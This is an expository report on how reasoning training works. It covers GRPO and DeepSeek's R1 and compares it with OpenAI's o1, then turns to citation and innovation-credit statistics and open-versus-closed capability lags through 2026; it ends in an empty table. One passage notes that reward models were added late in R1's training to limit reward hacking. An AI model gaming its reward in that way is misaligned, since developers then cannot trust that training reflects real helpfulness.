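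Reasoning training uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its working step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then gives an answer. Reinforcement learning makes chains that ended in a correct answer more likely, without anyone having to show the model examples of good chains.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that roughly matched the full version of o1 on maths and coding tests. Replicating GPT-3 had taken 23 months. Some people attribute the shorter lag to DeepSeek's own research, while OpenAI says at least some of it was due to copying.

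### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model attempts each question several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are those of the whole group's rewards. Aᵢ, the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt (if positive) or away from it (if negative).

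If the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any false starts in a correct attempt.

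| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A successful attempt changes the model most when successes are rare. If every attempt at a question fails, the model learns nothing from it, so reasoning training only works on a model that already succeeds some of the time. The pretrained model behind R1 solved 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. DeepSeek gave it 16 attempts per training question. With a 15.6 percent chance each time, at least one attempt would succeed on 93 percent of questions (1 − 0.844¹⁶). For a weaker model with a 1 percent chance, the figure would be only 15 percent. This is probably one reason the method didn't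 take off with the models of 2020 or 2021.

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for InstructGPT. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward partway through an answer. This network is usually about as big as the language model, and the prediction is difficult because a long chain of reasoning may reverse its earlier conclusions. GRPO saves a lot of memory by replacing the second network with the group's average reward. GRPO still isn't essential, since in DeepSeek's own comparison on a maths test, PPO did much worse with the usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

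### The public ingredients

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more problems when their prompts include examples with the working written out. Later that year another group found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could help even without examples. Both methods change only the prompt, so anyone with access to a good model could have discovered them. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, treat o1 as a case of developers building into a model what users had been getting with clever prompts. They argue that this route lets people outside the top labs contribute to leading models.

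STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google, followed in March 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning for each question, fine-tuned it on the chains that led to correct answers, and repeated this. STaR already had most of the elements of reasoning training. The main difference is that STaR trained the model only on its successes, while GRPO also pushes the model away from its failures.

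OpenAI researchers took a more expensive approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), paying people to judge individual steps in solutions to maths problems. They trained a reward model on the roughly 800,000 resulting labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions. Shao and colleagues also experimented with rewards for individual steps, but DeepSeek didn't use them for R1. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used them for o1.

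In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a model with seven billion parameters. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. This gain was modest compared with later ones, partly because a learned reward model scored the answers and the team limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, too few for the long chains of reasoning that later models produced.

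In November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1-preview, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published Tülu 3, a complete open recipe for post-training. One stage, which the institute called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewarded the model when a program confirmed its answer. A project of that size probably began well before OpenAI's announcement.

### What OpenAI disclosed

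OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported o1's scores but said very little about how the company had trained the model. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best general model at the time, solved 9 percent of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, while o1-preview solved 45 percent and the full o1 solved 74 percent. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think about each question.

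It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead, listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Rivals therefore knew which general approach worked and that it improved with scale, but they did not have the training details or the raw reasoning to copy.

Chinese developers responded quickly. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and Alibaba's Qwen team released one the same month. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI presented its own reasoning model in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) the same week that DeepSeek released R1. The Kimi team wrote that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models "has not produced competitive results". It used a different algorithm from GRPO but, like DeepSeek, did not use a second network to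 predict rewards or give rewards for individual steps.

### How DeepSeek made R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explained the method in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. From it they first trained R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. The model got one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The training problems covered maths, programming, science and logic, but not mathematical proofs, because a program couldn't easily check them.

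Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often by the end. Scores jumped after about 8,200 steps, when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, 64 times the limit in *DeepSeekMath*.

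R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain. To turn it into a product, the team went back to the pretrained model and trained it in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten from R1-Zero's correct answers.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
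3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning examples, for which the team generally kept only correct answers, much as in STaR.
4. More reinforcement learning, with reward models for helpfulness and safety added only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit the damage from reward hacking.

The extra stages did little to improve the model's scores in maths and science. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, two points above R1-Zero. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5 percent, four points below R1-Zero. The gains were much larger on programming-contest problems, where the model's rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029, and on a test of following precise instructions, where its score rose from 46.6 to 83.3 percent.

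The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same pretrained model, and with the December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths (%) | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, competition maths (%) | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
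| Aider, editing code in several languages (%) | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program could check the answers during training, but fell well behind on factual questions, because long reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned. The comparison is a bit loose, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Some AIME solutions may also have been in the pretraining text, which runs to July 2024, although the team removed passages that matched test questions. On a Chinese maths olympiad held after that date, R1 scored 78.8 percent and DeepSeek-V3 43.2, so memorised answers can't explain much of the gain.

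### What R1 cost

DeepSeek published the cost of the training in September 2025, alongside a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The total cost excludes salaries, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the pretrained model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Reasoning training therefore made up about 5 percent of the combined cost of pretraining and reasoning training.

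Compute had kept most groups from copying GPT-3, but it was a much smaller obstacle to reasoning training. DeepSeek had released V3's weights in December 2024, so another firm that knew what to do and made no expensive mistakes could have started from them and completed the reasoning stage for a few hundred thousand dollars.

*Nature*'s referees also had DeepSeek describe its data more fully and tone down its humanlike descriptions of the model. The revised paper explains that R1's reasoning uses "I" partly because the team rewrote its training examples that way, since users found it more engaging. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, welcomed the precedent because outsiders can't easily judge a system's risks if its developer keeps the process private.

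### Why the lag was so short

DeepSeek was already working on the problem. It had published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* seven months before o1-preview, and all eleven people who wrote that paper also worked on R1, so it needed no new algorithm or team after September. V3's pretraining text ends in July 2024, so preparation for V3 must have been well under way when OpenAI announced o1-preview.

OpenAI's announcement probably still mattered a great deal. *DeepSeekMath* reported gains of a few points from reinforcement learning on a small model that gave short answers. A year later, DeepSeek was running thousands of training steps on its largest model, with answers dozens of times longer. It would be strange to spend so much computing on this without some reason to expect it to work, and OpenAI had just provided one by showing that long chains of reasoning and more reinforcement learning both improved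 results. Three Chinese developers produced reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. Their timing fits a shared trigger better than three independent discoveries, although all three could also draw on the same published papers.

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a form of distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI also wrote in the memo of "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese firm had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, a law and policy website.

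DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that V3's pretraining text, which came from the web, included pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. They said they had not included this text on purpose, but that the pretrained model might have picked up some knowledge from it. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of the "first highly publicized distillation attack". Unintentionally training on AI-written web pages is very different from an attack, and other developers who train on web text do it too.

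DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out deliberate copying. The accusations from 2026 are weak evidence about R1, because the memo was mostly about how DeepSeek was training R1's successors. Copying o1's reasoning directly would also have been difficult while OpenAI was hiding it. The best evidence for DeepSeek's account is that the recipe works for other people. Tunstall told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek could still have had smaller kinds of help, such as using OpenAI's answers to tidy the fine-tuning data, but the main improvement in maths came during R1-Zero's training, which used no example chains.

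The lag was therefore short mainly because of DeepSeek's earlier work and what OpenAI's announcement revealed. If OpenAI had announced nothing, some other group would probably have built a comparable model by late 2025. The ingredients were public, and the training was cheap by the standards of large developers. Developers mainly lacked the confidence to let a big model write very long answers for thousands of training steps.

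The 130-day count also starts at OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI knew its results earlier. Press reports from November 2023 described an internal breakthrough that had worried some of the company's researchers. If that was an early version of the same work, OpenAI's real lead over DeepSeek was about 14 months, and most of that time passed before OpenAI announced the work.

After R1, the method spread even faster. Within weeks, the DeepScaleR project reported beating o1-preview on maths with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads from Hugging Face's model library. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

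### The teams behind o1 and R1

OpenAI credits 168 people with o1's reasoning research: 21 "foundational contributors", 7 leaders, 47 core contributors and 93 others. Jerry Tworek is the only leader marked "overall". The foundational group includes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left in May 2024, and Noam Brown, known for AI systems that play poker. The credits don't describe each person's role in any detail, so they don't show who had the main idea.

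Many of the people who built o1 had worked on reasoning for years. In 2021 twelve OpenAI researchers published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, in which one model checks another's solutions, and seven of them appear in o1's credits. OpenAI had also hired Jason Wei, who led the chain-of-thought work at Google and became one of o1's 21 foundational contributors. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, was among o1's leaders.

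DeepSeek was more specific about who did what. It names 18 core contributors to R1 and more than 170 others, including Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo jointly created R1-Zero and showed that rewarding only the final answer leads to long chains of thought. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for maths. Zhibin Gou found that GRPO worked better with a much looser limit on how much each update could change the model. Six of the core contributors built the training software.

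Nine of the eleven *DeepSeekMath* authors were among R1's core contributors. Wang was an intern from Peking University when the team wrote that paper, and two other interns, Zhihong Shao and Qihao Zhu, also joined the R1 core group. The team was small and had worked together for at least a year, which helps explain how it moved so fast once it knew which approach to pursue.

At OpenAI, by contrast, reasoning training came from different people than its earlier advances. None of the 13 researchers who wrote at least two of the central papers on human feedback appears in o1's credits, and neither does anyone who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper. OpenAI lost much of the group behind two major advances and still produced another, so its lead can't have depended on those people.

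## Who gets credit in the publication record, 2010 to 2026

The transformer, scaling laws, human feedback and reasoning training stand out in hindsight. Counts of papers, citations and smaller technical advances cover far more of the field than these four cases, but they include only groups that publish, and the leading developers publish less than they used to.

### Papers and citations

Cottier and colleagues compared companies up to mid-2023. They started with the 25 that scored highest on a mix of heavily cited papers and notable AI systems, dropped two that ranked that high because of a single outlier, and collected 66,175 AI papers. To avoid favouring older papers, they counted citations only in the year of publication and the three years after it. Multiplying each company's number of papers by its average citations per paper gives a rough citation total.

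| Company | Papers | Average citations per paper | Total citations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | 335,000 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 | 434,000 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | 186,000 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 | 36,000 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 | 69,000 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | 20,000 |

Google and Microsoft had the most total citations. OpenAI wrote about 0.25 percent of the papers, but its average paper drew more than five times as many citations as Microsoft's. Citations per author averaged 96 at OpenAI, 47 at DeepMind, 37 at SenseTime (a Chinese firm known for image recognition) and 26 at Microsoft.

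Most other Chinese companies scored far lower, although Tencent rose from under 10 before 2017 to over 30 afterwards. Cottier and colleagues suggested that Chinese firms might have a talent gap, but noted that much of their work never reaches the journals and conferences in the database. DeepSeek was founded weeks after their data ended and matched o1 on maths and coding a year and a half later, so a country's citation record was a poor guide to what its companies could build.

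OpenAI's figures needed many corrections. They came from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers, which had not linked the GPT-3 paper to OpenAI. It had credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper because one of the authors, Ilya Sutskever, had joined the company by then. It had also swapped two authors' employers, listing Sutskever under Google and Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google, under OpenAI. The reprint had over 18,000 citations, enough to distort the figures for a company that published so few papers. The team removed it and added 82 missing papers by hand, which cut OpenAI's citations per author by about 40 percent. Another database, Semantic Scholar, counts 4.2 times as many citations for OpenAI as OpenAlex does, compared with about twice as many for the average company. The ranking of the companies is more reliable than the numbers themselves.

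### Who originated the 26 innovations

Citations measure attention, so Cottier and colleagues traced 26 innovations through the ten largest publicly documented language models to get closer to measuring influence on the models themselves. Google, excluding DeepMind, originated 14 of the innovations, OpenAI five and Meta three.

Sorting the founding papers by their authors' employers gives the same totals. Of the other four, DeepMind produced two, the corrected scaling law and a reinforcement learning algorithm called A2C. Baidu and Nvidia jointly introduced mixed-precision training, which saves time and memory by storing most numbers with fewer digits. Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen, introduced rotary position embeddings, a way of marking word order used in Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. One of OpenAI's five, learning from human feedback, was joint work with DeepMind.

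The firms' shares depend on how the count treats joint work and on whether it counts innovations or papers. The 26 innovations come from only 23 papers, because the transformer paper accounts for three and a 2018 Google paper on writing Wikipedia articles for two.

| Counting rule | Google | OpenAI | Meta | DeepMind | Others | Top-three share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every firm involved | 14 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 79% | 3,090 |
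| Joint credit split equally | 14 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 83% | 3,450 |
| Joint credit split, one credit per paper | 11 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 80% | 2,990 |
| Joint credit split, DeepMind counted as Google | 16.5 | 4.5 | 3 | – | 2 | 92% | 4,480 |

Google's share ranges from 48 to 63 percent, and the top three hold at least 79 percent under every rule. How joint credit is handled makes little difference, but counting DeepMind as part of Google adds over 1,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

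The list is also concentrated among a few people. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight authors, co-wrote six of the 23 founding papers, and those six account for nine of the 26 innovations. Shazeer wrote two of them alone, one on a more efficient form of attention and one on a better formula for the layers between attention steps. Michael Auli co-wrote two of Meta's three papers. At OpenAI, six people (Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu) each co-wrote three of the company's five. Being listed as an author doesn't prove that someone had the idea, but it is hard to explain one person's link to a third of the innovations by generous author lists, especially when Shazeer wrote two of the papers alone.

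Google's innovations account for 55 adoptions across the ten models, OpenAI's for 19 and Meta's for 13. That is 3.9, 3.8 and 4.3 adoptions per innovation, so Google leads because it has more innovations on the list, not because each was more likely to be adopted. The average innovation reached only about four of the ten models, so many of the 26 would not count as breakthroughs. Some had little chance of qualifying because they were alternatives to one another. The list includes four ways of marking a word's position, and a model normally needs only one.

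The list also gives every entry the same weight. The transformer counts once, and so does its formula for marking positions, which made almost no difference in the 2017 tests. Weighting entries by compute saved would give the transformer most of the credit for pretraining.

### How far to trust the count

Several of the origins are disputable. Cottier and colleagues credit pre-normalization, a change in the order of operations that makes large transformers more stable to train, to a 2018 paper by Auli and Alexei Baevski at Facebook. They chose it because it was the earliest use in a transformer that they could find. Nvidia's Megatron-LM team, which found the change crucial, instead cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, and OpenAI had cited an image-recognition paper.

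The scaling law is credited to OpenAI, although Baidu published its power laws first. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, is credited to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022, but Google researchers had published the method under that name six months earlier. If the scaling law were credited to Baidu and instruction tuning to Google, Google would have 15 innovations and OpenAI would have three, the same as Meta and DeepMind. Google would remain first under any reasonable reassignment, but second place depends on a few judgement calls. A single entry, steering a model with examples in its prompt, accounts for at least seven of OpenAI's 19 adoptions.

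The choice of models puts OpenAI at a disadvantage. None of the ten models came from OpenAI, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lacked public documentation and GPT-3 was too small. Its ideas therefore counted only when a competitor adopted them. Meta had two models on the list and DeepMind had three, so both could raise their scores by using their own methods.

The list excludes innovations that came only from universities, since the study was about companies. The best-known exclusion is Adam (2014), which Diederik Kingma in Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba in Toronto developed to set the size of each adjustment to a network's weights. Most large language models use Adam or a variant of it. Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023), the public dataset behind the study, includes these innovations, but the published shares don't. The shares therefore show how industry's contribution divides among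 firms, but not how much of the total came from industry.

Cottier and colleagues themselves call their choices of innovations, origins and models "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat these results with particular caution.

### How much of the field belongs to industry

Estimates of industry's share of AI papers depend on what counts as an industry paper. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry author in 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for companies in the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers at ten top conferences and found that industry's share was 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022.

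The two figures for 2020 differ more than threefold because one is based on authors' employers and the other on funding statements. Funding statements are more precise evidence that a company paid for a particular project, but they give only a lower bound, and a company's own researchers have little reason to acknowledge it as a funder. The statements are better evidence of corporate support for academics. The database also failed to match three leading conferences, including NeurIPS, where the transformer, GPT-3 and InstructGPT papers appeared, so Gnewuch and Ruas had to substitute the next-ranked conferences.

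From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers met one study's threshold for high citation, compared with 4 percent of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2 percent of those with no funding statement. Industry-funded papers also cited each other slightly more than other papers did, and tended to cite recent work.

Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, likewise found that universities write the vast majority of AI papers, while papers with a company author get significantly more citations and online attention. Earlier work they review points to a change over time. Hartmann and Henkel compared 15,000 conference papers from 2004 to 2016 and found no significant advantage for companies, while Klinger and colleagues and Hagendorff and Meding found one in mostly later papers. In Klinger's study of about 90,000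 preprints, the gap remained after allowing for year, topic and number of institutions.

More citations don't necessarily mean better ideas. A famous company gets more readers, and people who build on a company's released software tend to cite the paper that came with it. But companies do seem to have taken up new topics earlier. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019 for fashionable terms such as "reinforcement" and "adversarial", and found that university papers trailed company papers by roughly two years. The lag is in what people wrote about, which may differ from what they knew.

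Companies make nearly all the leading AI models, although universities write most of the papers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry produced 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey, counts "notable" models, a broader group that qualifies through benchmark records, citations, wide use or historical importance. In 2023 companies alone made 51 notable models, universities alone made 15, and collaborations between the two made 21. Industry's share of notable models rose to nearly 90 percent in 2024.

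### What universities still originate

Splitting credit by firm hides some university work, even among the 26 innovations. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, counts as Google's, but two of the paper's three authors worked only at the University of Toronto, and the third, Hinton, divided his time between Toronto and Google. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with Google on Transformer-XL, which Cottier and colleagues cite as the source of relative position embeddings, and wrote much of the paper.

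Other important ideas came entirely or almost entirely from universities. Attention came from Montreal, direct preference optimization came from Stanford, and French and American laboratories developed learning from ranked preferences. FlashAttention, a 2022 method from Stanford and the University at Buffalo, speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory, and soon became a standard part of training software.

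Researchers could test each of these ideas on a few GPUs, and several needed only mathematics and a small model to look convincing. Companies have an advantage with ideas whose value appears at scale, such as the transformer and human feedback. The mostly academic Rosenfeld team was a partial exception. It got the right formula for scaling before DeepMind did, but it couldn't show what the formula meant for a 70-billion-parameter model and got little of the credit.

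*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) gives some statistical support for this division of labour. All-industry teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models. University teams more often produced unconventional work, and mixed teams resembled industry teams more than university ones. The measure of novelty is based on unusual combinations of earlier work, so it may miss an idea like the transformer's, which was simply to remove a component.

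### Team size

In a 2019 *Nature* study, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams more often produced work that displaced what came before, while large teams more often developed recent ideas further. The pattern probably holds in AI, but their evidence for that is indirect because they relied on the disruption index, which gives the transformer paper an unremarkable score.

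The founding papers of the 26 innovations are more direct evidence. Their author lists run from one person to 31, with a median of six. Of the 23 papers, 20 had eleven authors or fewer, and the exceptions were GPT-3 (31), DeepMind's corrected scaling law (22) and InstructGPT (20). Two of those needed very large amounts of compute, and the third needed a team of labellers. A small team was usually enough to originate a technique, and large teams were mostly needed for demonstrations. The list includes only successes, so it can't show that small teams succeed more often than large ones, and thousands of small teams published papers that no leading model used.

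Author lists have since grown so long that they are nearly useless for assigning credit. Guo, Song and Zhang (2025), in *When a Paper Has 1000 Authors*, cite Google's Gemini paper, which has 1,361 authors and collected around 4,600 citations in 19 months. The usual method adds all 4,600 to each author's record, more than most scientists earn in a career. Splitting them equally gives each author 3.4. Neither number identifies the six or so people who may have had the main ideas. Guo and colleagues point out that employers use such citation counts when they hire.

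### A narrowing field

The field has also concentrated on fewer topics. In an October 2026 study of 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, Lu and colleagues found that AI's share of the papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025. The Gini coefficient for citations, which is 0 when all papers are cited equally, rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 and then fell slightly. If citations were split equally within the top fifth of papers and equally within the rest, that rise would mean the top fifth's share grew from 80 to 89 percent.

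Researchers changed subfield 918,862 times, and 54 percent of those moves were into AI. AI was already a very large part of computer science, so that share is less surprising than it would be for a smaller subfield such as theory. Stronger evidence of a shift toward AI is that it gained more people than it lost in every year of the data. Mid-career researchers with above-average publication records were the most likely to move.

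Lu and colleagues argue that the field is using up its ideas. They count a noun as an idea if it appears in at least ten abstracts a year for two years running, and they find a burst of new nouns after AlexNet and another after the transformer, each followed by a decline. The number of nouns in use fell further below its estimated ceiling after the transformer than after AlexNet. The method is too crude to support their argument. "Attention" was an ordinary noun in abstracts long before 2014, so the method would not have counted the most influential idea of the decade as new. Lu and colleagues also accept that the period since 2022 is too short for firm conclusions.

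The date of the change is also doubtful. Their measure of keyword inequality was flat for decades and turned upward in 2017, which they connect to the transformer. But the first important outside uses of the transformer came a year later, so it could hardly have shifted the vocabulary of a whole discipline in 2017. Deep learning more generally is a more likely cause. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) uses a different measure, the average distance between the vocabularies of pairs of papers, and finds no sudden break. Computer-science papers have grown more alike at a nearly constant rate since long before 2022, with a slight slowdown since 2021. Both studies find that the field has narrowed, but a gradual narrowing fits the history better.

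Many conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation with 100 scientists, five of them prolific, Lu and colleagues found that this rule gave the prolific ones more influence over which papers got in, and so over what got credit. Accepted work clustered around the prolific scientists' tastes. The simulation illustrates a mechanism using invented parameters, so it can't show how large the effect is at real conferences. Lu and colleagues' data on real reviews do show a strain, as reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025.

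### What companies stopped publishing

All these counts depend on companies describing their work, and since 2023 the leading developers have described less of it. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave benchmark results but left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff in February 2023 that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

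The share of conference papers funded by industry fell from 11 to 9 percent between 2020 and 2022, which may be an early sign of this change. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies are moving to publishing on their own websites, where their work still attracts many citations. But the fall is small and predates GPT-4, and preprints could also explain some of it.

Computer-science submissions to the field's main preprint server rose 36.5 percent in the first ten months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, according to *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026). If a company submitted the same number of papers in both periods, its share of the total would fall by 27 percent (1 − 1/1.365). Counting papers would therefore make AI research appear to be spreading out, even if the same three companies were still producing the important ideas.

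Publication counts can also leave out young companies. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was too new to be included in Cottier and colleagues' publication figures, although its Claude 2 model already had one of the largest training runs they knew of.

Secrecy can move credit from one company to another. If the earliest publication gets the credit, OpenAI would probably get none for reasoning training, because its o1 announcement gave no method that others could cite. The credit would go to STaR or to DeepSeek, and a future count based on papers would omit OpenAI's demonstration that the approach worked at scale.

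## How long leading developers stay ahead, 2023 to 2026

Once developers stopped publishing their methods, outsiders could no longer use papers to date ideas. They can still test the models, so recent estimates of who leads mostly measure capability lag, the time one developer or group of developers takes to match another's earlier scores. By this measure, the best open-weight models were roughly three to ten months behind the best closed models in 2025 and 2026, depending on the test and the method.

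### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

To find the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and looks for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. For January to May 2026, the average lag by this method was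 four months.

That rule favors open models. Requiring the open model to have a strictly higher score increased the lag to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at about three months. The calculated average over nearly three years was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. In 2024 the gap closed for a while, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the gap is widening, especially since the two estimates cover different periods and use slightly different methods.

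Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which a Chinese developer passed in May 2024. The average is about twice the three-month lag for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that some of the best open models, including Llama, were American. Another is that this comparison treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point, a stricter rule than the resampling test.

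The measured lead also depends on how the calculation treats the gaps between releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5, the model just below it, and five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the model just above it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each group and compare the lines. This avoids choosing between the two models, but it can hide a real break in the trend.

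The leading American developers are much closer to each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it 23 days later. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it after 14 days. Each new leader scored 0.3 to 3.5 points higher than the previous one, but the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlapped every time, so neither company had a clear lead.

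### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of skills in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI had earlier tested DeepSeek V4, and the results are in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. Epoch AI lists its newer results in *Open-weight models*.

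| Open-weight model | Tester | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
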